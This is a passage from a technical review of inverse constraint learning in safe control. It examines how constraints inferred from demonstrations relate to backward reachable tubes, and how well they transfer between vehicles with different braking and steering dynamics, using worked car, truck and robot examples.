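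These true labels don't always match the BRT. For the pendulum, the expert's barrier function is positive inside an ellipse. A pendulum at rest at an angle of 0.14 lies outside this ellipse, although a small constant push within the permitted range could hold it there forever, so the true labels mark some safe states as unsafe. An expert that follows this filter has no reason to visit those states, and an ideal learner would infer that everything outside the ellipse is unsafe, which is a larger set than the BRT. The comparison therefore tests whether a program can recover the labels behind the expert's behaviour, which may differ from the BRT.

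### Collisions and successes

The table gives the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal.

| System | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Successes, inferred labels | Successes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

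On the pendulum, the difference is smaller than the variation between repeats. The point never collided but failed to reach its goal in about a fifth of the runs. Part of this comes from the task, since the point also failed to reach its goal in 14% of runs with the true labels. When the goal is directly behind the obstacle, a filter that only removes the motion toward the obstacle can leave the point stuck in front of it. The learned constraint also forbade areas far from the obstacle, which the demonstrations rarely covered.

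The car is the most useful of these tests for showing what the algorithm infers. It can't stop, so a filter that treated only the square as dangerous would often act too late. A collision rate of 1.8% therefore suggests that the inferred labels covered most of the states from which the car could not avoid the square. This evidence is indirect because Yang and Sibai did not compute the car's BRT and compare it with the inferred set. They did plot the pendulum's labels and judged by eye that they were right for most of the failure set and most of the states that lead to it.

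The quadrotor crashed about eleven times as often with inferred labels as with true ones. When Yang and Sibai dropped the shortcut and trained the barrier function in every round, the collision rate fell from 17.1% to 9.3% and the success rate rose from 77.2% to 87.6%, while training took about 25% longer. That would account for half of the gap in collisions, though the two collision rates overlap given the variation between repeats. For the point, dropping the shortcut made training take 2.7 times as long and changed the results very little.

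They also ran the quadrotor without a barrier function, using the inferred constraint directly. The controller simulated each action on a grid 0.05 seconds ahead and, among those that avoided forbidden states, took the one closest to the reference. It crashed in 32.1% of runs with 10,000 candidate actions and in 24.2% with 90,000. If the inferred set were exactly the BRT, this check should nearly always prevent crashes, because from any state outside the BRT some action leads to another state outside it. Some of the crashes may come from the grid, since a finer one helped. The rest suggest that the constraint itself was wrong in places. The barrier function did better, with about the same running time as the 10,000-action grid, perhaps because its training smooths out some of these errors.

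Yang and Sibai compared their method with two others that learn barrier functions from safe demonstrations. ROCBF marks the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, assuming the expert stopped there for a reason. iDBF first copies the expert's behaviour, then simulates actions that the copy would rarely take and marks the resulting states as unsafe. Neither method accounts for whether the expert gave up anything by avoiding a state.

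ROCBF collided in 69.3% of the car's runs and 75% of the quadrotor's. With the point, it never collided but reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs. iDBF did nearly as well as Yang and Sibai's method on the pendulum but crashed the quadrotor in 65.7% of runs. These results support the idea that knowing the expert's goal helps distinguish unsafe states from safe ones the expert didn't visit, at least on systems with few state variables. Yang and Sibai suggest that iDBF's labelling would cause fewer problems in larger state spaces, where the simulated states it labels unsafe are less likely to fall among the expert's safe ones.

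Their method is sensitive to the threshold for calling a state unsafe, and they recommend trying several values on separate validation data. However, an engineer has to recognise collisions to count them in a validation run. This is easy with a wall but harder with tailgating, the kind of constraint for which the method is most attractive.

### Does the BRT make policy search faster?

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that an inferred BRT reduces the samples needed to train a safe policy on the same system, but does not test this.

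The argument shows that knowing the constraint is better than knowing nothing about safety, but not that the BRT is better than the failure set. By Lemma 4.1, the two constraints permit exactly the same policies, so replacing the failure set with the BRT doesn't reduce the number of policies to search.

The BRT could still help by giving earlier warning. Suppose the car in front of the wall makes ten decisions a second and starts braking at 24 m instead of 25 m. It brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall two seconds later at 4 m/s. If the algorithm penalises only the crash, the penalty comes 20 decisions after the mistake, and all 20 were the best available. The algorithm has to learn that the mistake came before them, which usually takes many runs. If it penalises entering the BRT, the penalty comes at the moment of the mistake, and the program can end the run there and skip the remaining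 20 steps.

This saves samples overall only if the samples saved on later tasks exceed those used to find the BRT. If the inner loop trains one policy per task in each epoch, 200 tasks and five epochs require training 1,000 policies before the first new task begins. An inferred constraint that is too large would also rule out some good policies, and faster training would not make up for that.

A direct test would train policies for new tasks on the same vehicle under the failure set, the true BRT and the inferred constraint, then count the samples needed in each case to reach the same performance. Neither research team did this. Yang and Sibai measured how long a filter takes to train and run, but didn't compare policy search with and without the BRT.

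The paper that reports the BRT result also compares the BRT to a value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates the total future reward from each state. An agent with an accurate value function can choose well by looking one step ahead. The BRT plays the same role for safety, because looking one step ahead is enough to tell whether an action leads into it. Yang and Sibai's quadrotor controller that tried actions on a grid used the inferred constraint this way. It needed no policy training, but it crashed in at least 24% of runs.

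The same researchers also suggest using inverse constraint learning as another way to compute BRTs. This method needs neither a known failure set nor the grid that limits a Hamilton-Jacobi solver to about five or six state variables. The quadrotor, with six state variables, is the only system in these two papers near that limit, and the inferred labels did worst on it.

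## Moving an inferred constraint to a system with different dynamics

Exact inverse constraint learning returns the demonstrator's BRT, so anyone who reuses the result on another vehicle plans that vehicle's motion around the limits of the first. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* writes this as an optimisation problem. Let $\text{BRT}_{\text{dem}}$ be the tube inferred from the demonstrator. The target system has the same state variables but different control authority, and it looks for its best policy outside that tube:

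$$\pi^\star = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, \mathbb{1}[\cdot \in \text{BRT}_{\text{dem}}]) = 0.$$

The paper compares this policy with the one the target would find under its own tube, $\text{BRT}_{\text{tar}}$. It covers transfer from a perfectly agile demonstrator to a less agile target, from a less agile demonstrator to a more agile target, and from a moderately agile demonstrator to a non-agile target. The comparison relies on reasoning about sets. The researchers inferred a constraint for each of two simulated vehicles but never trained either vehicle under the other's constraint.

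For example, the car in front of the wall can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the truck at up to 4 m/s², so at 20 m/s the car's BRT reaches 25 m from the wall and the truck's reaches 50 m.

### Why the target stays safe

A policy that stays out of $\text{BRT}_{\text{dem}}$ forever also stays out of the failure set, because the failure set lies inside every BRT computed from it. This holds for any target system, even one with weak brakes. So if the inferred set is exact and the target plans with a correct model of its own dynamics, any plan that always satisfies the inferred constraint avoids failure.

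It may cost reward, though. To stay out of $\text{BRT}_{\text{dem}}$ for good, the target must also avoid every state from which it could not help entering that set. Under the target's dynamics these states, together with the set itself, are $g_{\text{tar}}(\text{BRT}_{\text{dem}})$. Since $g$ preserves inclusion,

$$\text{BRT}_{\text{tar}} = g_{\text{tar}}(\mathcal{F}) \subseteq g_{\text{tar}}(\text{BRT}_{\text{dem}}).$$

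The target therefore avoids every state it should, but it also avoids any states in the larger set but not in the smaller one, even though they are safe.

### A truck's constraint in a car

A car given the truck's constraint must stay more than 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, although it could stop in 25 m. In the race to the line one metre from the wall, starting 61 m out at 20 m/s, the car needs 3.8 seconds under its own constraint. Under the truck's constraint it needs about 4.8 seconds, because it has to start braking after 11 m and slow down at 4 m/s², like the truck.

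Here $g_{\text{car}}$ adds no states to the truck's set, because from any state outside that set the truck has a policy that stays outside, and the car can copy that policy. The same holds whenever the target can do everything the demonstrator can, so the excess caution is exactly the difference between the two tubes. This difference grows with speed, and at 40 m/s the car must begin braking 200 m from the wall instead of 100 m.

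The optimisation problem can also have no solution. If the car starts 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, it could stop with 15 m to spare, but it is already inside the truck's BRT, so every policy breaks the constraint at the first instant. The paper assumes that some policy satisfies the transferred constraint, and lists infeasibility as another limit on transfer.

This car would need 0.56 seconds of full braking to leave the forbidden set, so its total violation can't reach zero. A method with an adjustable multiplier therefore raises the penalty for violations without limit, until the task reward hardly matters. A program that ends a run at the first violation would end every run at the start and learn nothing. Both problems arise because the car starts in a state that only the truck needs to avoid.

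### A car's constraint in a truck

When the demonstrator can stop or turn away instantly, its BRT is the failure set. The paper concludes from Lemma 4.1 that the inferred constraint then transfers to a less agile target without loss, because the target plans around the obstacle itself using its own dynamics.

For a moderately agile demonstrator and a non-agile target, the paper reaches a different conclusion. It notes that $g_{\text{tar}}(\text{BRT}_{\text{dem}})$ is a superset of $\text{BRT}_{\text{tar}}$ and infers that the target will avoid states from which it could have stayed safe. The inclusion is correct, but it doesn't show that the superset is any larger. The paper itself orders the tubes so that the more agile vehicle's lies inside the less agile vehicle's. With that ordering, the properties of $g$ give

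$$\text{BRT}_{\text{tar}} = g_{\text{tar}}(\mathcal{F}) \subseteq g_{\text{tar}}(\text{BRT}_{\text{dem}}) \subseteq g_{\text{tar}}(\text{BRT}_{\text{tar}}) = \text{BRT}_{\text{tar}}.$$

The chain of inclusions begins and ends with the same set, so all the sets in it are equal. The target system therefore avoids exactly its own BRT, and the transferred constraint does not reduce its reward. This correction is not in the paper, but it requires only the paper's nesting assumption, an infinite horizon, and an exact inferred set.

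A truck travelling at 20 m/s must begin braking fully at least 50 m from the wall to stay out of the car's set, just as it would to stay out of its own. If it starts just over 50 m away, it is about 12.5 m from the wall when it has slowed to 10 m/s, while the car's set at that speed reaches only 6.25 m. The gap between the truck and the car's set closes only as the truck comes to rest at the wall. If the truck starts braking less than 50 m away, it enters the car's set before it hits the wall.

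The paper's two simulated vehicles could test how well an inferred constraint transfers. The non-agile vehicle's control ranges lie inside the agile vehicle's, and both face the same wind, so the agile vehicle's backward reachable tube (BRT) lies inside the non-agile vehicle's. If the inferred sets were exact, the non-agile vehicle should earn as much reward when trained under the agile vehicle's constraint as under its own. The agile vehicle should earn less reward under the non-agile vehicle's constraint than under its own on tasks that pass close to the obstacle.

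Inferred sets are not exact, and their errors restrict a less agile target system more. If missing demonstrations lead the network to mark a safe patch of road as forbidden at every speed, a car approaching at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop before the patch, while a truck needs 50 m. A constraint moved to a less agile system may therefore be overly cautious in practice, but the excess caution comes from gaps in the data and would vanish with full coverage.

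During training, a truck that brakes too late is also penalised later under the car's constraint than under its own BRT. If it starts braking 49 m from the wall, one metre too late, it enters the car's set four seconds later, when it is one metre from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. It hits the wall 0.3 seconds after that, so a penalty for entering the car's set comes almost as late as a penalty for the crash. The best policy is the same under both constraints, but an algorithm that learns by trial and error may need more runs to find it under the car's constraint.

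### Checking the set without planning ahead

All of this assumes the truck plans with its own dynamics until it has stopped. A simpler program might only check whether the truck's current state is in the car's set, and brake at the edge of that set. At 20 m/s the truck would then start braking 25 m from the wall and hit it at about 14 m/s.

Many planners look only a few seconds ahead. The table gives the distance from the wall at which such a planner would start braking fully, for a truck moving at 20 m/s. One column is for a planner that avoids only the wall, and the other is for a planner that avoids the car's BRT.

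| Seconds the planner looks ahead | Avoiding the wall (m) | Avoiding the car's BRT (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 18 | 34 |
| 2 | 32 | 41 |
| 3 | 42 | 46 |
| 4 | 48 | 49 |
| 5 or more | 50 | 50 |

The truck needs 50 m to stop, so it crashes under any planner with a horizon shorter than five seconds. At every shorter horizon, the car's set is still better than the wall alone because it already includes the distance that even a car would need to stop.

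A safety filter built for the car fails on the truck in the same way. The filter from the wall example uses $B = d - v^2/16$ and lets $B$ fall no faster than $B$ per second. At 20 m/s it first brakes at 45 m, when the truck can no longer stop in time. The required braking increases as the truck approaches the wall, and at about 30 m and 18 m/s it exceeds the truck's limit of 4 m/s², so no allowed action meets the filter's condition. Even if the truck then brakes fully, it hits the wall at just under 10 m/s.

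An engineer could keep the inferred labels and retrain the barrier function with the truck's dynamics. Yang and Sibai's training penalises breaches of the rate condition, which the truck can't meet at the edge of the car's set, so retraining would tend to shrink the region the filter protects. Reusing the car's barrier function skips this step. Adding a fixed margin to the car's set wouldn't replace retraining, since the truck needs 25 m more than the car at 20 m/s and 100 m more at 40 m/s.

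### Vehicles with different strengths

The paper's three cases all assume nested BRTs. A van and a motorbike violate this assumption if the van brakes harder but steers more slowly. For example, suppose each vehicle is heading for the middle of an 8 m wide log lying across a road. Each can either brake or swerve, but not both, and keeps its forward speed while swerving. The van brakes at 8 m/s² and can move 4 m sideways in two seconds. The motorbike brakes at 4 m/s² and can move 4 m sideways in one second.

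| Speed (m/s) | Van's own BRT reaches (m) | Motorbike's own BRT reaches (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 (brakes) | 10 (swerves) |
| 20 | 25 (brakes) | 20 (swerves) |

The van can safely get closer to the log than the motorbike at 10 m/s, but the motorbike can get closer at 20 m/s. If the van inherits the motorbike's constraint, it must start braking 29 m from the log at 20 m/s, even though neither vehicle's own BRT reaches beyond 25 m at that speed. If it waited until 26 m, it would slow to 8 m/s only 5 m from the log, where it would be inside the motorbike's BRT, which reaches 8 m at that speed. The van stays safe, but it avoids a set larger than either vehicle's BRT because it has to allow for the motorbike's weak brakes at low speed and its own slow steering at high speed.

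Changes in the disturbance work like changes in control authority. Suppose a car learns on flat roads, where it needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, and then drives on roads that may slope toward the wall, where it needs about 33 m. The flat-road BRT lies inside the sloping-road BRT, so a planner that allows for the slope starts braking at about 33 m under either constraint. Conversely, a car that learned on possibly sloping roads brakes about 8 m too early on flat ones.

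No inferred constraint fully protects a planner that does not allow for the slope. A policy trained on simulated flat roads under the flat-road BRT brakes too late on a sloping road and hits the wall. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, describe this as a general weakness of constrained reinforcement learning. A policy can satisfy its constraints in training and break them in use because the training model differs from the real environment. They therefore train a policy to satisfy its constraints under uncertainty about the model. The problem isn't peculiar to constraints inferred from demonstrations, because a policy can break a perfectly specified constraint in the same way.

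### When the inferred set leaves out part of the failure set

The safety argument requires the inferred set to contain the whole failure set, but some constraints explain the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly without containing it. For example, the hollow rule from the wall example forbids only the strip of states where the car is up to 1 m short of its stopping distance, which is enough to protect a car that starts outside its BRT.

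Suppose we apply the rule to a sports car that brakes at 16 m/s² and starts 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s. It needs only 12.5 m to stop, but the first car would need 25 m, so the sports car starts on the far side of the strip. To stop safely it would have to cross the strip, which the rule forbids, although the rule allows it to drive into the wall at full speed.

This matters for algorithms that look for the smallest constraint. On the warehouse ramp that forks into two pits, Scobee and Sastry's selection rule marks the ramp as forbidden and leaves both pits unmarked. That constraint keeps a wheeled robot safe, but it would allow a robot that can climb down from the rim to enter a pit.

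Missing data can cause similar gaps. If the demonstrator and the unconstrained learner both have a top speed of 20 m/s, the classifier has no examples at higher speeds, and its scores there depend on how the network extrapolates. A target with a top speed of 30 m/s could then reach the wall through states that the network marks as safe, even if every score below 20 m/s is right. The theorem avoids this problem because it applies only when the learner visits every state, including those that only a faster target would reach.

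### The comparison with value functions

The paper compares a BRT to a value function and a failure set to a reward function. A reward function scores a single moment, while a value function depends on the dynamics because it accounts for what the system can do next. In safe control, the signed distance $h$ corresponds to the reward and the safety value $V$ to the value function.

The race to the line shows both relations. Suppose each vehicle receives a reward of $-1$ per second until it crosses the line, and both start 61 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

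| | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per second | −1 | −1 |
| Value: total reward until the line | −3.8 | −4.8 |
| Signed distance to the wall (m) | 61 | 61 |
| Safety value (m) | 36 | 11 |

The car and the truck have the same reward and signed distance, but different values and safety values. Using the car's value function for the truck would overestimate what the truck can achieve in every state where braking matters. Reusing the car's BRT would cause the same problem.

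Researchers often justify inferring rewards from demonstrations by arguing that rewards transfer to new systems and policies don't. By analogy, inverse constraint learning is meant to recover something like a reward, but it recovers something more like a value function. The paper adds that the usual transfer argument often relies on the unstated assumption that the reward is defined on features that don't depend on the dynamics. The paper's experiments gave the network the raw state instead.

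Inferred rewards also transfer less well than the analogy suggests. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under a wide range of assumptions about how experts choose, demonstrations leave the reward too ambiguous to guarantee transfer when the dynamics change, even if the change is arbitrarily small. One source of ambiguity arises when the reward depends on the state an action leads to. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chance. A reward of 1 for each has the same average as a reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y, so the expert behaves the same under both. If the chance of X rises to 51%, the averages become 1 and 1.02, and an alternative worth 1.01 is better than this action under the first reward but worse under the second.

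Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound how much reward a learner can lose when its expert had different dynamics. They compare it with a learner whose expert had the same dynamics as its own:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d, \qquad d = \max_{s,a} \big\lVert T_{\text{learner}}(\cdot \mid s,a) - T_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\rVert_1.$$

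Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in any state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives each step's reward less weight than the one before, and $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next states after action $a$ in state $s$. The distance $d$ ranges from 0, when the two dynamics are identical, to 2, when some state and action lead to entirely different next states under each.

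The bound is useful for small random differences, such as a slightly more slippery floor, but not very useful for a car and a truck. On a fine grid, the two land in different cells after one step of full braking, so $d = 2$ even if the cells are neighbours. For any $\gamma$ of one half or more, the bound is then at least $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is already the most that two policies can differ in total reward.

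Viano and colleagues restrict their rewards to states because the quality of an action depends on the dynamics. The same problem affects constraints that score state-action pairs. The forbidden set is already too large for a sports car that can stop in 12.5 m, and the classifier that forbids the original car to brake gently 26 m from the wall would add another needless rule. If the recorded action is the position of the brake pedal, the same position also produces a different deceleration in each vehicle.

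A borrowed BRT has one advantage over an ambiguous reward. A target that plans with its own dynamics and uses the demonstrator's exact BRT as its constraint can err only by being too careful. With the wrong reward, it may pursue something too much or too little, and which one can't be known in advance.

### Published transfer results

Most work on inverse constraint learning applies the inferred constraint in the environment that supplied the demonstrations. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes transfer to new environments as largely unexplored. Studies that report transfer seldom change the dynamics in a way that would separate the backward reachable tube (BRT) from the failure set.

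Anwar and colleagues come closest to the paper's transfer problem. They inferred a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting area. Ant moves backwards more easily than forwards, and the true constraint forbade every state with $x < -3$. They then used the inferred constraint to train a simple robot called Point, which earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units, and a version of Ant with two legs disabled. With their method, both robots reached expert-level performance, averaged over five seeds. The researchers took this as evidence that constraints transfer between bodies.

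For Point, the experiment largely removed the effect of dynamics on the inferred constraint. The two robots have only their position in common, so the researchers retrained the constraint network on the $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone. This network can't mark a place as forbidden at one speed and safe at another. An expert can stand still anywhere on the permitted side of the line, so with full coverage an exact learner would mark only the other side as forbidden, which is the failure set.

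Ant with two disabled legs is an instance of the paper's third case. The researchers disabled the legs by setting their motor torques to zero, which the healthy Ant could also choose to do. The healthy robot can therefore do everything the damaged one can, and its BRT lies inside the damaged robot's. Under the correction to the third case, the transfer should not reduce performance, and the expert-level performance fits that prediction. But this is a weak test, because for a slow robot the BRT of a line is hardly larger than the failure set. If Ant walked at 1 m/s and could slow down at 2 m/s², the BRT would extend only 25 cm beyond the line, so a small excess of caution would barely change the rewards.

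Anwar and colleagues give the speed limit as an example of a rule that all vehicles share, but the two sets usually coincide for this rule. A driver at the limit can stop accelerating at once, so no state below the limit makes speeding unavoidable, unless the vehicle is on a slope too steep for its brakes. Transferring a speed limit successfully would therefore be little evidence that an inferred obstacle constraint also transfers.

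Yue and colleagues compared two ways to represent what an expert avoids, as a constraint or as a correction added to the reward. The correction simplifies the learning problem. In their example, a path through an unsafe state earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of $-1.5$ on the unsafe state explains this choice, since it lowers the unsafe path's reward to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe path earns 0.5. With the same correction, the unsafe path earns 1, so the agent takes it. A hard constraint forbids the unsafe state whatever the rewards are.

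Their upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn the constraint is larger by a factor of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. Their safety guarantee also covers only the state-action pairs that break the rules in both environments. If a truck inherits a car's constraint, the guarantee does not cover coasting at 20 m/s when the truck is 51 m from the wall, because this is safe for the car but would take the truck into its BRT within a tenth of a second. The truck can still avoid this mistake by planning ahead to the states near the wall that are off limits for both vehicles. If the constraint permits a small amount of violation, the guarantee no longer holds even for pairs that break the rules in both environments.

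They also bound the reward that can be lost by transferring a constraint, assuming the true constraint is the same in both environments. One part of the bound multiplies the squared error of the inferred constraint by the squared sine of an angle between the two sets of dynamics. The angle is zero when the dynamics are identical and grows as they diverge. The other part depends on how well the constraint performs with the new rewards under the old dynamics. The theorem covers finite state spaces and requires policies that visit every permitted state with some minimum frequency.

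Their main experiments used four small grids. The agent moved at random 5% of the time in the source grids and 10% of the time in the target grids, which also had a larger reward at the goal. In the target grids, policies trained with the reward correction entered forbidden cells, while policies trained with the inferred constraint converged to zero violations and to the expert's reward. This is good evidence that hard constraints transfer to a new reward better than penalties do. It is weak evidence about transfer to new dynamics, because the higher rate of random moves makes the agent slip more often but doesn't change which cells it can reach, so a worst-case BRT would be the same in the source and target grids.

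In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) split the expert's overall reward into a task reward and a remainder that serves as a soft constraint. In new scenarios, their method reached task-success rates up to 72% higher than the next best method. They also ran it on two physical robot tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the remainder should be independent of the task, so the method is meant to transfer constraints between tasks. Because the remainder is an amount of reward, a large enough reward elsewhere should be able to outweigh it.

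The *ILCL* paper tested this method again, along with those of Kim and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues, on constraints about the order of events, such as avoiding blue regions until the agent has visited a green one. The test environments had new layouts of the regions, a wavy surface to wipe instead of the one used in training, or holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10. All three methods broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of test runs on every task. They had also done badly in the training environments because they can't express a rule about order, so these failures are weak evidence about the effect of changing dynamics.

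*ILCL* had the fewest violations, but on the peg-insertion task its policies still broke the constraint in 63.3% of test runs. Most of the violations were slight, and a run counted as a failure if it broke the constraint at even one step. The researchers attributed part of the problem to policy training, which penalizes violations but sometimes accepts them in exchange for more reward. To measure the error in the learned constraint separately, they took example constraints and kept only runs that satisfied the learned constraint. Those runs broke the true constraint 7.8% of the time on average. In these examples, then, the constraint transferred fairly well, but the policies often failed to obey it.

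Another experiment moved a constraint from simulation to a physical robot arm, which does change the dynamics. After four hours of training on the hardware, the arm inserted pegs into holes tilted at angles it had not seen. The constraint concerned the angle of the peg and its contact with the hole and the gripper, which are mostly geometric. The hardware result was qualitative, with no violation rate.

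Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification*, report that a difference between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. This is consistent with the safety argument for a borrowed BRT, which requires a correct model of the target and an inferred set that contains all the failures. Their learner doesn't reliably meet either condition. A policy trained in one environment and used in another has the wrong model, and a constraint fitted with the wrong model can miss failure states in the real environment.

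For example, if the simulated learner has a lower top speed than the real vehicle, it never visits the fast states near the wall, so the classifier doesn't learn to mark them as forbidden. If the simulated learner has a stronger engine than the expert, it reaches safe states that the expert can't reach, and the classifier marks those as forbidden. A wrong dynamics model can therefore make the inferred constraint too small in some places and too large in others.

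Xu and Liu address this by adjusting the constraint until policies trained for robustness match the expert's demonstrations, and they report that it works in both discrete and continuous environments. Yue and colleagues point out that the method covers a set of dynamics that the designer fixes in advance, with limited variation. It could prepare a constraint for a wet road or worn brakes, but it would cover a truck only if the designer had included trucks in the set.

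## Ways to recover the failure set itself

Safe demonstrations from one vehicle don't show whether it avoided a state because the wall is there or because it could not have braked in time from there. A planner for a new vehicle needs to know where the wall is. Recovering that takes extra information, which can come from demonstrators with different dynamics, knowledge of which variables failure depends on, or an explicit model of how the demonstrator moves.

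### Intersecting the sets from several vehicles

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes collecting demonstrations under different dynamics, inferring a constraint for each set of dynamics, and taking the minimum of the inferred scores at every state. The minimum is high only where every score is high, so a state is forbidden only if it lies in all of the inferred sets. The paper suggests this as future work and does not test it.

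Every demonstrator's BRT contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. The intersection excludes any state from which at least one demonstrator can stay safe. If the BRTs are exact, the intersection therefore equals the failure set only if, from every other state, at least one demonstrator could avoid failure.

This condition is hard to meet when the BRTs are nested. At 20 m/s, the car's BRT reaches 25 m from the wall and the truck's reaches 50 m, so their intersection is the car's BRT and the truck's demonstrations add nothing. Adding a sports car that brakes at 16 m/s² would reduce the intersection's reach to 12.5 m. Reducing it to 1 m would take a vehicle that brakes at 200 m/s², about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. Demonstrations from ordinary road vehicles therefore cannot show that a car doing 20 m/s one metre from a wall has not failed yet.

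Vehicles with different strengths add more. The van and the motorbike approaching a log have BRTs that reach these distances:

| Speed (m/s) | Van (m) | Motorbike (m) | Intersection (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

Below 16 m/s the van's brakes set the limit, and above that speed the motorbike's steering does. The intersection is smaller than either BRT and matches the BRT of a single vehicle that brakes like the van and swerves like the motorbike.

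Different conditions can serve the same purpose as different vehicles. Take the non-agile vehicle from the wind experiment, and suppose it drives in a steady, known wind of 0.6 m/s from the west. Anywhere on the east side of the obstacle it can cancel its own speed and let the wind carry it away, so only states on the west side can be in its BRT. In a steady east wind, only states on the east side can be. No state outside the obstacle is in both sets, so two batches of demonstrations in opposite winds would recover the obstacle exactly. (In still air one batch would do, because this vehicle can stop.)

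Intersecting inferred sets can remove a safe state that one set wrongly marks, but it also removes any part of the wall that even one set misses. Suppose ten inferred sets each have a 20% chance of wrongly marking a particular safe state and a 5% chance of missing a particular state in the wall, independently of one another. The intersection will almost never mark the safe state, but it will miss the wall state 40% of the time. To guard against a single omission, a designer could forbid any state marked by all the sets, or all but one. On nested vehicles, however, that rule returns the BRT of the second most agile one. With the sports car, the car and the truck, it gives 25 m instead of 12.5 m.

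Omissions are most likely where a vehicle has no data and its network has to extrapolate, such as the wall at 30 m/s for a truck that can only reach 20 m/s. Each inferred constraint should therefore count only at states that its own learner visited.

The method also requires each inferred set to contain the whole failure set, so it does not suit algorithms that search for the smallest constraint. On the warehouse ramp that forks into two pits, Scobee and Sastry's rule marks the ramp for a wheeled robot that can't turn back. For a robot that can climb off the ramp, the rule marks the pits, so the intersection of the two sets is empty.

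The demonstrators must also share a failure set. The wall example doesn't reveal this condition because it measures distance from the front bumper. In a forest, a truck 2.5 m wide touches the trunks on both sides of a gap that a car 1.8 m wide can drive through. If the state is the position of the vehicle's centre, the car and the truck have different failure sets, and the intersection keeps only the car's failure set. A planner that used this set for the truck would drive the truck into the gap.

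### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Expert demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which dynamics the learner requests them under. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies this choice for rewards instead of constraints. In each round, the learner picks from a fixed list of possible dynamics, and an expert demonstrates the same task under the one it picked. This suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

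Each environment reveals some parts of the reward and hides others. Villin and colleagues measure what an environment reveals by how much a slight change in the reward would change the expert's best policy. No number of demonstrations in an environment can detect a change in the reward that leaves the best policy there the same. Their algorithm first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics that would reveal the most about the parts still uncertain.

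The worst loss over the listed dynamics provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. For dynamics outside the list, there is an additional loss from parts of the reward that no listed dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations can't reduce it.

In one test, the list contained ten randomly generated environments, some much more alike than others, and the learner received 100 demonstrations. Its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.24 with demonstrations from a single environment, 0.20 when it cycled through all ten, and 0.13 when it chose actively from the start. In a set of 100 random mazes, active choice performed as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The environments were small, with at most 49 states, and the theory requires a reward that is linear in known features.

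The additional loss has a close counterpart in constraint inference, because states from which none of the available demonstrators can escape stay in the intersection however many runs the learner records. But two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward almost completely, whereas a second vehicle helps with a constraint only if it can escape from somewhere the first could not. After watching a car, a learner would gain nothing from a truck that is worse in every respect, but a good deal from a motorbike. This work does not include a comparable algorithm for choosing a constraint learner's demonstrators.

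One finding that probably carries over to constraint learning is that the algorithm often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert with no reachable goal wanders evenly, which shows that the cells it can reach are all worth the same. This wandering would also help a constraint learner, because it covers many more of the safe cells than an efficient route does.

### Limiting what the constraint can depend on

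The BRT depends on the car's speed, while the wall does not. A learner whose constraint can't depend on speed therefore can't represent the car's BRT. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests learning constraints on *features* (quantities computed from the state) that do not depend on the dynamics, but does not try this.

Let $\phi(s)$ be the features of state $s$. If the classifier sees only $\phi(s)$, its best score for a feature value $z$ is

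$$\hat{c}(z) = \log \frac{\sum_{s:\, \phi(s) = z} \rho_0(s)}{\sum_{s:\, \phi(s) = z} \rho_E(s)},$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_E$ are again the visitation densities of the unconstrained learner and the expert. The score is infinite only if the learner visits some state with that value and the expert visits none.

If distance from the wall is the only feature, a distance is forbidden only if the expert is never there at any speed. The expert is never 4 m from the wall at 20 m/s, but she passes that point at 8 m/s in the race to the line and could also stand there, so 4 m is allowed. The only positions she never occupies are inside the wall, so the same braking data that gave a 25 m tube now identify the wall itself as the constraint.

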